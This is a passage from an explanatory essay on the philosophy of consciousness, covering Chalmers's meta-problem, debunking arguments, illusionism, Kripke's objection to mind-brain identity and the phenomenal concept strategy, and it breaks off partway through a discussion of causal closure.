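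Someone who accepts that inverts are conceivable faces a different puzzle, which philosophers call psychophysical harmony. The puzzle is why feelings and behaviour fit together so well if they could have been paired in so many other ways. Being kicked feels bad, and we avoid it. Resentment feels bitter and goes with coldness towards the offender, though it might have gone with kindness.

Goff thinks evolution does not explain the fit between how pain feels and what it makes us do, although he often hears that it does. Natural selection favours animals that feel pain when injured only if pain already makes them avoid injury. In a world where pleasure made animals flee and pain attracted them, selection would have favoured those that enjoyed being injured, because they would have fled from predators and raised as many young as their counterparts here. Evolution can explain why we avoid kicks,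 but not the link between avoiding them and finding them unpleasant.

Functionalists can easily explain why pain and behaviour match. On their view, a state is pain because it makes people flee, protest and dread its return, so the match is no more a coincidence than the fact that poisons are harmful. Their opponents need a further explanation, and the proposals so far are ambitious. Some philosophers have argued that the match is evidence for God. Goff considers this an overreaction, but he suggests that there are laws of nature that work from the future to the present and steer the world towards goals such as this match.

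The contrast somewhat favours functionalism. But the solution is easy because functionalists define pain by its role, and anyone who rejects that definition will also reject the solution. Goff's laws could also affect the thought experiment. If they determined only which feelings accompany which brain processes, the trace would stay the same. But if they ever changed what neurons do, they would violate the stipulation that only known physical laws act on Ana's brain.

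## If the report of pain is fully explained, why believe in anything further?

Anyone who thinks there is more to Ana's pain than its role has to explain how she knows about the rest. Suppose a friend tells her that scientists will one day explain pain completely, and Ana answers, "They could explain everything in my brain and still not explain how it felt." The investigators can use the trace to show how her friend's comment reminded her of the throb, how her brain compared that memory with what she knows about nerves, and why she chose those words. They can explain her answer without adding a feeling beyond the pain's role.

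Ana says that no mechanism could explain her feeling, but a mechanism explains why she says so. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with her.

### Chalmers's paradox

Chalmers raised this difficulty against his own view, and it has occupied him since he was a student. His first serious article on consciousness, in 1987, argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about it. *Papers on consciousness*, his annotated list of his work, describes another early paper about the "odd fact" that our claims about consciousness should have a reductive explanation even if consciousness itself has none. In *The Conscious Mind* he called the difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgement, a phenomenal judgement being one about experience, such as "It hurt". It comes from four claims, all of which he found plausible:

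1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge about their experiences.
3. The physical facts do not logically settle what people experience.
4. People know that they have experiences.

The first two claims imply that physical facts explain Ana's judgement that the kick hurt. If the third is also true, those facts don't settle whether she felt anything. Her zombie twin would make the same judgement for the same physical reasons and be wrong. The fourth claim requires that Ana know she is right, but it is then hard to see how she could.

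Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, turned the paradox into a research programme. The meta-problem is to explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. Strictly speaking, it is an easy problem, because saying "no mechanism could explain how it felt" is behaviour. Chalmers asks for an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, which do not mention experience. Otherwise, someone could answer that Ana finds her pain inexplicable because it is inexplicable, which would reintroduce the hard problem. He invited people on every side to work on this, and 39 colleagues replied in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, according to Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*.

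### The debunking argument

Mathematicians think that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the prime numbers, is a hard problem, and the obvious explanation is that it is one. In the early twentieth century, many people wondered how fairies had come to live in Cottingley, in the north of England, because they had seen photographs of cardboard cut-outs. Once we know about the cut-outs, we have no reason to ask how the fairies got there.

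Both comparisons come from Fin Moorhouse's *No ghost in the machine* (2025), an essay that he posted online in December of that year. He thinks that the hard problem is like the fairies. His argument, which he takes from Chalmers, goes like this when applied to Ana:

1. Ana's belief that no mechanism could explain her pain has a complete explanation, and that explanation does not depend on the belief's being true.
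2. A belief with an explanation of this kind is not justified.
3. So Ana's belief is not justified, and she should give it up.

A reader who agrees with Ana cannot escape the debunking argument by pointing to his own experience instead of hers. His conviction also has a trace, so the argument applies to his belief for the same reason it applies to everyone else's. He is not like the Pope, who, as Moorhouse says, can reasonably think that anyone else who believes they are the Pope is deluded.

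The argument applies only to some claims about pain. Moorhouse imagines a tennis player, Alice, who stops a game because her knee hurts. She is telling her opponent that something is wrong with her knee, and nothing in neuroscience could show that she is talking nonsense. Later, in a discussion about consciousness, she pinches herself and says, "Look, I feel pain right now!" If she means a raw, private quality that no psychology could capture, Moorhouse thinks he can debunk her claim. Similarly, he would accept Ana's "It hurt" as an ordinary remark about being kicked and reject only what she adds when her friend brings up science.

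### Does the explanation leave the pain out?

The first premise is stronger than the claim that the investigators never mention experience, because an explanation can depend on something it does not mention. Chalmers points out that one can explain human behaviour as a computation without mentioning neurons, although neurons carry out the computation. Experience might likewise be what carries out the structure that physics describes, as Russellian monists hold. Ana's pain would then have helped to cause her sentence, and the trace would include the pain under a name such as "voltage".

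This defends the pain's causal role better than it defends Ana's knowledge that she is in pain. If something without feeling had implemented the same structure, she would have believed the same thing. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Celene's thoughts on consciousness* similarly complains that Russellian monism may save mental causation "on-paper" but still faces the usual objections about knowledge.

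Most physicalists reply more simply that the pain is one of the brain processes in the trace, so of course the explanation depends on it. A technician can explain everything on a phone's screen in terms of pixels, but there are still words on the screen, because the words are made of pixels. Moorhouse accepts the point about words. In a note, he answers the reply itself by saying that an explanation of what people say about consciousness will leave no room for the "deep", "intrinsic" or "extra" properties they have in mind. He then admits he feels he is going round in circles.

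His case against this kind of physicalist doesn't depend on the note. He argues that two beliefs fit together badly:

- There are deep facts about what people feel, beyond what they do, say and judge.
- These facts are physical.

The physicalist may say that Ana's pain is whatever makes her pull her leg away and cry out, but it seems to her that she cries out because it hurts, and that she could have hurt in silence. If he says it is the process by which she judges that she is injured, she will object that a judgement isn't painful. Combining the two accounts only gives a longer list of the same sort of thing. Moorhouse infers that someone who insists on deep facts will find every physical candidate inadequate. He compares the claim that one of them must nevertheless *be* the pain to the Catholic doctrine that bread literally becomes the body of Christ while still looking and tasting like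 bread. As a child he couldn't refute the doctrine, partly because he couldn't tell what it meant. He concludes that physicalists who take deep facts seriously should either give them up or accept something as elaborate as dualism.

The difficulty is real, but "deep" combines several ideas. Moorhouse uses it for facts that lie below the surface, that we can discover, and that do not depend much on context. His example is gold, which differs from fool's gold because its atoms have 79 protons. Being gold is therefore a deep fact, and also a physical one. He then adds that facts about consciousness are supposed to be "extra", over and above the physical facts. A physicalist can consistently accept that pain is deep in the way gold is and deny that it is extra, but she still has to explain why pain seems extra when gold doesn't.

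### Can Ana know something that her belief does not depend on?

The second premise is false as it stands. Suppose Ana believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise did not cause her belief, and we could explain the belief completely without mentioning that sunrise. But her belief is justified, because the regularities that produced the sunrises she has seen will also produce the next one.

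A debunker can repair the premise by saying that a belief is unjustified if its explanation gives us no reason to expect it to be true. Someone who believes experience is something further can reply that laws link brain states to experiences, so whatever makes Ana judge that she is in pain also reliably brings pain with it. Chalmers believes in such laws. But the evidence for them would have to come from cases where somebody already knew she was having an experience, so Ana's knowledge of her pain can't be based on those laws. Chalmers doesn't rest his own case on reliability either. In *The Conscious Mind* he says that a merely reliable link would leave open the possibility that he is a zombie, and he is certain that he is not.

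Chalmers relies instead on the idea that people know their experiences directly, which philosophers call acquaintance. Ana's evidence that her shin hurt was the pain itself, not her limp, so explaining the limp and her report of pain doesn't take that evidence away. Her zombie twin would also claim to be acquainted with a pain, but he thinks the twin would lack the evidence that Ana has. Similarly, people who dream that they are eating breakfast may say the same things as people who are eating it, but people can still know what they had for breakfast.

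The comparison is limited because a real breakfast affects what the person at the table believes, whereas Ana's judgement might not depend on her pain. This possibility makes the fourth claim in Chalmers's paradox hard to accept. Even sympathetic philosophers find it puzzling. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) treats acquaintance as the key to both consciousness and the meta-problem, but admits that it is unclear how being acquainted with the contents of experience can supply data for a theory of experience.

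Chalmers also thinks that experience can be part of a belief. While her shin is throbbing, Ana can think "it feels like *this*", and the throb may be part of that thought, much as a quoted word is part of the sentence that quotes it. If so, her twin cannot have that belief, only a thinner one of the form "I have special knowledge of something that is hard to explain in physical terms". Chalmers calls these thinner beliefs quasi-phenomenal judgements and allows that zombies might share them. The trace completely explains Ana's thinner belief, but if Chalmers is right it does not completely explain the richer one, so the first premise of the debunking argument is false of the richer belief.

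It is odd, though, that the thinner belief alone is enough to make Ana say what she says. The throb has also probably stopped by the next day, so it can't be part of what she thinks when she talks to her friend. Chalmers could reply that remembering a pain involves a faint experience of its own, but Ana is talking about the original pain, not that faint experience.

Neither reply will persuade someone who doubts that the disputed kind of experience exists, because both assume that it does. Someone who is sure that his own pain is evidence can consistently ignore the debunking argument. But he can no longer use as evidence Ana's sentence or the fact that many people say similar things, because the investigators have explained why people would say them whether or not such experience exists.

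### Illusionism

The debunking argument, if it works, shows that Ana's belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Learning that the Cottingley photographs were faked leaves open whether there are fairies somewhere else. Keith Frankish, the philosopher who named illusionism in 2016, gives a reason to go further and reject the belief. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify our confidence in experience once we have explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks any answer would need major metaphysical assumptions, probably either a non-physical substance or a mysterious intrinsic subjectivity, whereas saying that nothing is left over assumes much less.

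Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, describes illusionism as denying the phenomenal properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious. Illusionists can still accept that Ana is sincere and that the kick harmed her. It put her in a state that seized her attention, distressed her and left her resentful, and they can care about her distress as much as anyone else does. They differ from the functionalists of the previous section mainly over what she means when she talks about "how it felt". A functionalist says she is referring to something with a certain role. An illusionist can agree with Chalmers that she is trying to refer to something beyond any role, but hold that no such thing exists.

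Armstrong compared the mistake to a stage trick. A magician puts a black cloth over a woman's head and stands her in front of a black background. The audience don't see her head, and they think they see that she has no head. In the same way, when Ana attends to her pain, she doesn't notice that it is activity in neurons, and she thinks she notices that it is something else. Dennett instead uses the "user illusion" of a computer desktop. Dragging a file into a folder doesn't move anything from one place to another inside the machine, but the picture is useful because it hides the details. He thinks people's view of their own minds is simplified in a similar way.

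Many people feel that this view refutes itself. An audience can be wrong about a woman's head because how things look can differ from how they are. Pain doesn't seem to allow that difference, since if it seems to Ana that she hurts, then she hurts.

Illusionists reply that "seems" is ambiguous. It can mean that Ana has an experience as of hurting, which they deny. It can also mean that her brain represents her as having a painful quality, so that she is disposed to judge that she has one, dwell on it and complain about it. They accept this second claim, and the trace explains it. The word "illusion" is slightly misleading because most familiar illusions are visual and come with experiences. An illusion in Frankish's sense requires only that a system represents something incorrectly.

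So illusionism is consistent, but illusionists still have to explain why seeming to hurt, if it is only a matter of representing and judging, is so unlike other judgements. Ana also judges that Canberra is in Australia, and Chalmers notes that people can represent their own beliefs without finding them mysterious. Illusionists also have to explain why this illusion is unusually hard to disbelieve. Someone who has measured the two lines in a visual illusion still sees one as longer, but easily believes that they are equal. Few people manage to believe that their experiences lack the kind of feel that Frankish says they lack. The philosopher François Kammerer calls the question of why illusionism is so hard to accept the "illusion meta-problem". Moorhouse leans towards illusionism, but he describes looking out of a plane window at an intensely blue sky and failing to convince himself that there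 was nothing raw or private about the colour.

An illusionist can say that the theory predicts this resistance. Chalmers imagines a realist replying that the evidence is that people feel pain, not that they resist the theory. The illusionist denies that this is evidence, and the two can repeat themselves indefinitely. Chalmers admits that the illusionist's side of the conversation is more interesting, but he still thinks the realist is right. He has also said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

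### A program that cannot explain its own states

Both sides would learn from a detailed mechanism that produces sentences like Ana's. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about suffering, published a short program that takes a toy sensory input, works out its general characteristics, and prints a message expressing puzzlement about why those characteristics feel conscious. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a more elaborate "software agent" to illustrate an illusionist account. Moorhouse admires it but says one has to "squint extremely hard" to see its outputs as intuitions about consciousness.

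A made-up program shows the idea in a few steps. It has sensors for pressure, stretching and heat, each giving a number from 0 to 10, and it combines them into a single score:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{pressure} + 0.3 \times \text{stretching} + 0.1 \times \text{heat}$$

A kick gives readings of 8, 6 and 1, so the score is 4.8 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 6.7, which the program rounds to 7. A pinch gives 5, 2 and 1, for a score of 3.7, which rounds to 4. The program passes only the rounded number to a second part, which answers questions and has no access to the sensors or the formula. This second part does have a text file that describes the machine's circuits, but the file doesn't identify which circuit produces a 7.

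| Question | What the answering part does | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| Was the kick worse than the pinch? | Compares 7 with 4 | "Yes, much worse." |
| What is the feeling made of? | Looks for components of the 7 and finds none | "It isn't made of anything." |
| How do you know you have it? | Looks for evidence behind the 7 and finds none | "I just know." |
| Could your circuits explain it? | Searches the file for the 7 and finds nothing | "No. They leave it out." |

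The last three answers resemble philosophers' claims about pain: that it is simple, that we know it directly, and that physical facts do not explain it. All three are wrong or misleading here. The 7 came from three readings and a formula, and anyone who can see the formula can explain the number. The program gives these answers because one part of it cannot access information that another part has.

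The program shows that a system can report a simple, inexplicable quality that it doesn't have, which illusionists need to be possible. It shows much less about people, because the programmer chose the words in the last column and could have made the program print "I don't know" whenever a search came back empty. A magician's audience makes the mistake of going from "I can't find an explanation" to "there is no explanation", but the program takes that step only because somebody wrote it into the code. Moorhouse draws a related distinction between an AI system that talks about consciousness because people trained it to and one that comes to do so by itself.

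Limited access cannot be the whole explanation. Ana has no access to how her brain stores the fact that Canberra is in Australia, yet she doesn't find that fact ineffable. This is why Chalmers thinks an internal model of one's own states is probably a key part of any solution to the meta-problem but far from a solution by itself. A missing link between two ways of describing a state may not be enough either. David Papineau rejects dualism, as Frankish does, but his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) calls it highly implausible that the conceptual gap between physical and phenomenal facts explains people's intuitions.

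The investigators could test this idea on the simulated Ana, though the result wouldn't settle whether the kick hurt. They could add connections so that the parts of her brain that produce her reports also receive information about how her pain arises, and then have the man kick her again. If she now said, "I see, it's just my nerves telling me to look after my shin," that would suggest her earlier conviction came from limited access to this information. If she followed every step and was still as puzzled as before, illusionists would need another mechanism to explain her conviction.

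### Do most people think there is a hard problem?

A solution to the meta-problem should also explain who has these intuitions. If only philosophers have them, the cause may be something they read. Chalmers assumed in 2018 that the intuitions are widespread but noted that there was little research on this. Psychologists had studied whether people think that a self could move to another body, or that a company could feel pain, but hardly anyone had asked whether people think that science could explain experience. Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo were an exception. Participants in their study judged that it is relatively hard for science to explain phenomena that are tied to subjective experience or to which a person has privileged access.

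In another study, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that people have no general concept of experience that covers both, and so no general hard problem. Chalmers replies that he would expect this result, because "see" more readily suggests a function and "pain" a feeling. If he is right, a kick brings out the intuition better than a coloured patch does.

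In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, Berent (2023) argues that the intuitions come from two biases. People tend to think of the mind, and especially knowledge, as separate from the body, and they tend to think that living things have an inner essence located in the body. Together these biases would explain why Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, seems to change so much when she first sees red. On this account, people think of seeing red as a bodily event that changes her essence, but they think of her textbook knowledge as separate from her body and so don't expect it to have that effect.

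Berent recruited native English speakers online and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how transformative an experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. In her first four experiments they compared Mary with other people, or compared two versions of Mary:

| People analysed | Changes they rated | Which they rated transformative | Correlation with "shows up in the brain" |
|---|---|---|---|
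| 25 | Mary sees red; a billiards player learns the laws of motion | Mary's | 0.36 (not quite significant) |
| 57, in two groups | Mary sees red; a painter learns the science of colour | Mary's | 0.48 |
| 29 | Mary sees a red rose clearly; the rose flashes by without her noticing | Seeing it clearly | 0.51 |
| 56 | The same two as in the previous row | Seeing it clearly | 0.63 |

In the fourth experiment, participants also judged whether mental traits would survive in a copy of a person's body or in an afterlife. They thought knowledge and beliefs were less likely than other traits to appear in the copy and more likely to appear in the afterlife, as Berent expected of people who think of knowledge as separate from the body.

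Berent takes these results to count against Chalmers's explanation of the intuition. If people were impressed by Mary's experience because they sensed it was non-physical, they should have said it was less likely to show up in her brain, but they said it was more likely. However, she acknowledges that she had to add assumptions to Chalmers's view to get this prediction. Those assumptions are doubtful, because Chalmers thinks experiences go with brain activity and so would also expect Mary's scan to change.

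Participants also rated only how much an experience would change Mary. Nobody asked them whether a complete account of her brain would explain what red looks like, so the ratings don't measure the hard problem. Berent may have explained why seeing red for the first time seems important, but it is less clear that she has explained why it seems inexplicable. Her results make the second impression harder to understand, because people who readily place an experience in the brain might be expected to think that brain scientists could explain it. She says that her experiments cannot show whether consciousness is distinct from the physical. In a study closer to Ana's case, researchers would give volunteers the fullest available account of how a kick comes to hurt, check that they had understood it, and ask what they thought was missing.

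## Could the pain be the brain process even if the account does not show it?

Ana here is again the living woman, not the simulation. Her pain might be one of the events in the trace even though nobody could work that out by reading it. Identity theorists hold that pain is a physical process in the brain, just as water is H₂O. If they are right, the investigators have already described her pain, but only as neurons firing.

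Unlike Lewis, the physicalists in this section think nobody could deduce from the meaning of "pain" and the trace that the pain is the brain process. They accept the explanatory gap but deny that it shows that anything in Ana is non-physical.

In *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026), an interview, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin supposes that neuroscientists have found a brain process that occurs when, and only when, someone has a certain experience. Most people would then ask why the process gives rise to the experience. McLaughlin thinks people who put it this way are assuming that there are two things, one producing the other. There may be only "one kind of state that we conceptualize in two very different ways", in which case no mechanism links the process to the experience. He would accept that the process and the experience are identical because this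 explains the correlation better than rival views do. One rival view, which he finds enormously implausible, is that a basic law of nature ties the two together. He admits that the identity view faces formidable challenges, the best known of which comes from Kripke.

### Kripke's objection

According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), earlier identity theorists thought that statements such as "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" were true but might have been false. Kripke (1980) argued in *Naming and Necessity* that this was a mistake. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but someone else might have, so the description "the inventor of bifocals" could have fitted a different person. A name such as "Benjamin Franklin" is what Kripke calls a rigid designator, which picks out the same thing in every possible situation. If an identity statement joining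 two rigid designators is true, it could not have been false.

Kripke thinks that "heat", "pain" and the scientific terms paired with them are all rigid. So if Ana's pain is the firing of her C-fibres, neither could have happened without the other. Yet it seems that either could have, and an identity theorist has to explain why it seems so.

There is a good explanation for why molecular motion without heat seems imaginable. People who think they are imagining it have confused heat with the sensation by which they recognise it. They are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat, perhaps because the local creatures have different nerves. That could happen, but the heat would still exist.

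The same explanation fails for pain. An identity theorist might say that people who seem to imagine C-fibres firing without pain are only imagining them firing without being *felt* as pain. Kripke replies that without the feeling of pain there is no pain, so these people have imagined what the theorist says is impossible. The cases differ because we perceive heat through a sensation distinct from it, whereas Ana feels her pain directly.

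Kripke illustrates the contrast between heat and pain by imagining what God would have to do to create each. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel that motion as heat is a separate task. But after making Ana's C-fibres fire, God still seems free to decide whether she feels pain, a tickle or nothing. If God really has that choice, the pain is not identical to the firing.

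An identity theorist might say that the brain state could have existed without being a pain, because it counts as a pain only through its causes and effects. Kripke calls this absurd, since it implies that the very pain Ana felt could have existed without being a mental state. But he concedes that the failure of the usual analogies is "no proof that no moves are available". He has shown that the identity theorist needs another explanation of why brain process and pain seem separable.

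### Is pain really unlike heat?

Polák (2022), in *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument*, thinks Kripke's contrast comes from using the two words inconsistently. Kripke uses "heat" for something outside us and "the sensation of heat" for what we feel, but he uses "pain" only for what we feel. Polák attributes this difference to convention. He imagines a world in which "pain" refers to a type of bodily damage. People there could say that Ana was in pain even if she felt nothing, and "pain is such-and-such a physical process" would work just like "heat is the motion of molecules". He adds that if there are unconscious pains, pain does not have to be felt, even as we use the word.

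This may be right about the word "pain", but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Kripke could accept this use of the word and still ask whether the *feeling* of pain is a brain process, and he could ask the same about the feeling of heat. Polák treats pain and heat alike, but how the feeling of each relates to the brain is as puzzling as before.

Polák's other objection is empirical. Kripke assumes that the same brain activity could occur with or without conscious pain. Polák argues that the evidence is against this, and that evidence should limit what we infer from imagination. However, someone who thinks that laws of nature tie non-physical pains to brain processes would also expect the activity and the pain to always occur together, so we can't use this evidence to choose between that view and identity theory. Polák says he is only challenging Kripke's argument, not arguing for identity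 theory.

Lewis avoided the objection more simply. He defined pain as whatever state has a certain causal role, and because a different state could have had that role, he denied that "pain" is rigid. Physicalists who accept the explanatory gap cannot give this reply, because they reject his functional definition.

### Two ways to think of one pain

These physicalists usually look for Kripke's missing explanation in the way people think about their experiences. A phenomenal concept is one that a person uses when, to take the example from Sundström (2011), in *Phenomenal concepts*, she attends to how a current pain feels and thinks about that feeling as such. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar named the resulting defence of physicalism the phenomenal concept strategy. For Ana, it goes like this:

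1. Ana can think of her pain by what it does or what it is made of, as "the state that made me limp" or "the firing of those neurons".
2. She can also think of it from having it, as "that feeling".
3. No reasoning leads from concepts of the first sort to the second, and the trace contains only the first sort.
4. So "that feeling is the firing of those neurons" will look arbitrary to her even if it is true.
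5. Physical facts explain why she has both sorts of concept, so a purely physical person would face the same gap.

Byrne explains in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* that we pick out water by features such as being liquid, transparent and drinkable. Chemists can show that H₂O has these features. But on the physicalists' account, "that feeling" refers to Ana's pain directly, so there is no list of features for the investigators to find in the trace.

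If the strategy works, physicalists still can't explain in physical terms why the kick hurt, but they can explain in those terms why they can't. They can also answer Kripke by saying that the brain process and the pain seem separable because two unconnected concepts refer to one thing, not because anyone has confused the pain with its appearance.

The simplest version compares "that feeling" with "now". Someone could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is, yet nobody concludes that "now" refers to something non-physical. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) replies that this sort of ignorance depends on a person's own position. Ana might not know which brain state she is in, but an observer with all the physical facts would. If that observer had never felt pain, she still wouldn't know what the state is like for Ana. So "that feeling"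 seems to do more than point to a state, and most physicalists have looked for a richer account of the phrase.

### Recognising a feeling and quoting it

Brian Loar's 1990 paper is the classic statement of the strategy. Loar thought that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A walker who knows no botany may see a cactus and think "one of those again", while a botanist thinks of the same plant under its scientific name. The walker recognises the cactus by a second property, how it looks to him. Loar held that recognising a feeling involves no second property. If someone kicks Ana again next month, she can think "that feeling again" and recognise it by the feeling itself.

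In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau criticises the idea that our perceptual concepts refer to whatever we are disposed to recognise with them. That idea seems to leave no room for mistakes. If the same held for feelings, and Ana took a cramp for the pain of the kick, her concept would cover cramps too, so she would have made no error.

Papineau's own earlier proposal was that phenomenal concepts work like quotation marks. They have the form "the experience: —", and either a current experience or an imagined copy of one fills the blank. While Ana's shin throbs, her thought "that feeling" contains the throb. A thought can be about a pain without containing one, but she may conclude that thoughts about neurons leave the pain out because nothing hurts in them. Papineau thinks everybody intuits that mind and brain are distinct before encountering any philosophical argument, and that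 the structure of phenomenal concepts explains this intuition.

Ana's case raises a problem for this proposal. The next day she can truly think, "I'm not having that feeling now, and I'm not imagining it either." If her concept of the feeling always had to contain the feeling or an imagined copy of it, that thought would always be false. Papineau revised his account to allow such thoughts, comparing the concept of a feeling to the one someone forms on seeing an unfamiliar bird in the garden. In his view, the person stores a sensory template that later sightings reactivate, and information about the bird accumulates in it.

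Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, handles absent pains differently. She says that a phenomenal concept contains an experience only when people apply it to what they are feeling at that moment. Thoughts about yesterday's pain, or someone else's, depend on these basic uses but don't contain a pain. In the basic uses, unlike in most thoughts, what a thought is made of helps determine what it is about. Any neurons with the right causal connections to water, for example, could carry a thought about water.

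Balog uses this account to explain both zombies and the explanatory gap. Zombies are conceivable because "that feeling" comes with no description that could contradict the physical story. The gap arises because Ana learns something substantial about the throb by having it, namely what it is like, but learns nothing about its causes or function.

One objection is that such close contact with a brain process should reveal that it is a brain process. Trogdon, in *Revelation and Physicalism*, considers an argument of this kind, based on the claim that phenomenal concepts reveal the nature of experience. He thinks the argument does not directly refute physicalism, but that the claim may still undermine the phenomenal concept strategy. Balog's answer to the objection is that Ana's pain shows her what it is like, which is essential to it, but does not show her every true description of it.

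### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers accepts that a feeling can be part of a thought, and has his own version of the quotational account. He objects to using such accounts to defend physicalism. Let P be all the physical truths, as before, and let K be the fact about Ana's concepts that is supposed to explain why she faces a gap. He asks whether we can conceive of P without K, as in a physical duplicate of Ana whose concepts lack the special feature.

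1. If P without K is conceivable, the physical facts do not explain K.
2. If P without K is not conceivable, K does not explain Ana's epistemic situation.
3. So either the physical facts do not explain K, or K does not explain Ana's epistemic situation.

Chalmers uses "epistemic situation" to mean which of a person's beliefs are true, which are justified, and which amount to substantial knowledge. The first premise repeats the reasoning behind the original gap. If a physical duplicate could lack the special feature, the trace doesn't make clear why Ana has it.

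The second premise depends on what zombies know. If P without K is inconceivable, Ana's zombie twin has K too. But when Ana thinks "I know what that felt like", she has substantial knowledge of a pain, and her twin had no pain to know about. Since the twin has K but lacks this knowledge, K can't account for Ana's knowledge.

Chalmers supports this with an imagined debate between two zombies. One says that they are conscious only in a functional sense, and the other insists that there is more to their consciousness than that. The physicalists he is addressing think the second speaker would be right if the two were human. Chalmers says that the first is right in the zombie world. So zombies do not share our epistemic situation, even though they say the same things we do.

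Chalmers applies the dilemma to the quotational account by asking how an engineer would see it. Suppose she builds a system that places an internal state N inside a representation of the form "that state: N", then replaces N with a different state, M, and leaves the connections unchanged. She would have no reason to expect the system to know anything different about itself. But if Ana had felt an itch instead of a throb, she would have known something different. Chalmers calls accounts that start from circuits "thin" and accounts that start from feelings "thick". Physical facts might explain a thin account, but a thin account does not explain what Ana knows. A thick account might explain what she knows, but it takes her experience for granted.

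### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is that zombies know as much as we do. Chalmers thinks Papineau leans toward this reply, because Papineau suggests that a silicon duplicate without experience would match a conscious person in what its thoughts refer to and what it knows. On this view, Ana's twin knows about some other internal state just as Ana knows about her pain. Chalmers answers that when people conceive of a zombie, they conceive of a being that has neither experience nor an equally good substitute to know about. His argument needs only that such a being is conceivable. His answer seems right against physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable and that Ana's knowledge of her throb is more than the ability to point at an internal state. An illusionist, who grants less, could accept that Ana and her twin are in the same position.

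Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara argues that the second premise misdescribes why zombies don't share our epistemic situation. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so they are the wrong test if sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our psychological attributes. This objection may show that the test is flawed, but it doesn't obviously help physicalists. If what Ana knows depends on the state that zombies lack, physicalists still have to say how the physical facts explain that state.

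Balog accepts both of the conclusions that Chalmers thinks are damaging. She points out that K can be described in two ways, and that the answers depend on the description:

| Description of K | Do the physical facts explain it? | Does it explain what Ana knows? |
|---|---|---|
| "A certain neural state is part of her thought" | Yes | No |
| "The throb is part of her thought" | No | Yes |

Chalmers wants one description that gets "yes" in both columns, and Balog agrees that none exists. But if the throb is the neural state, both rows describe the same fact. The strategy's only failure would then be that it can't connect the two descriptions by reasoning, and it predicts that failure. The gap about concepts has the same source as the gap about pain.

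This assumes that the throb could be the neural state, which is the point in dispute. Balog says so, and argues that Chalmers is no better off, because he must assume that a gap in explanation always indicates a gap in the world. Each side can defend itself if allowed its own starting point, but cannot refute the other without it. She calls this a stalemate and thinks no experiment would break it. She expects that only comparing the two theories as wholes, by how simple they are and how much they explain, could do so.

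Chalmers and Balog disagree less here than they seem to. Chalmers claims in this paper only that the phenomenal concept strategy gives physicalism no support, not that he has refuted physicalism. Balog mainly wants to show that physicalists can hold their view consistently, so both can be right. The strategy can help someone who already thinks that pain is a brain process, for instance because the theory is simpler, to explain why the identity looks arbitrary, but it gives little reason to believe the identity to someone who doubts it.

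### Do identities need explaining?

Perhaps the investigators are asking for an explanation that no identity has. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. A biographer can explain why Clemens took the name and how readers found out, but not why Clemens and Twain were the same man. If Ana's pain is a process in the trace, the question "Why is that process pain?" may have no answer either.

Block and Stalnaker's argument about water supports this reply. They think reasoning from the physical facts cannot rule out "ghost water", a non-physical stuff that accompanies H₂O everywhere and does all the same things. Chemists ignore that possibility and identify water with H₂O. If chemists can do this without deducing the identity, it seems unfair to demand a deduction from someone who identifies pain with a brain process.

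Chalmers and Jackson reject Block and Stalnaker's argument, but Chalmers adds that even if it succeeds, pain and water are different cases. People can clearly conceive of a zombie, but not of something physically identical to water that isn't water. Balog, although a physicalist, also thinks the cases differ. If ghost water existed, the word "water" would refer to it and H₂O together, so it would make no sense to say that water merely accompanies H₂O, whereas it does make sense to say that pain merely accompanies a brain process, even if that is false.

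An identity may be acceptable without a deduction, but it may still be reasonable to find "pain is a brain process" puzzling when "water is H₂O" is not. Chalmers notes that if identities need no explanation, the original explanatory gap disappears, so physicalists don't need a theory of phenomenal concepts to deal with it.

Suppose that pain is identical to a brain process and that this identity needs no explanation. Then the kick hurt because it caused a certain process in Ana's brain, and that process is pain. An investigator who had never felt pain could give this explanation and be right. Reading about Ana's pain would not put her in pain, but that is no more mysterious than the fact that reading about digestion would not feed her. Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, calls the difference between the observed brain and subjective experience an "experiential gap" and thinks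 that biology can fully explain it.

As a scientist, she would have a more serious problem, because she could not establish from the trace alone that the pain is the brain process. She would need to match brain processes with the reports of people in pain. Even then, as with Levine's hydraulic aliens, she might not be able to tell from those matches whether the pain is the firing of those neurons or a procedure that other parts could carry out.

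She also could not deduce how a brain process would feel if no one had ever undergone it. She could calculate its physical effects, as Broad's archangel could for ammonia, and she could guess how it would feel from its similarity to processes that people had reported on.

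## What would experience do if it were something further?

Suppose Ana's hurting is neither one of the processes in the trace nor an illusion. It must then act somewhere between the kick and her words, but the trace seems to show no gap where it could. Each neuron fires because of the currents that reach it, and the investigators can follow those currents back to the man's shoe.

*The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (2021) defines causal closure as the assumption that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to produce it. Closure causes trouble when we combine it with three other claims that many people find plausible:

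1. Ana's hurting is not physical.
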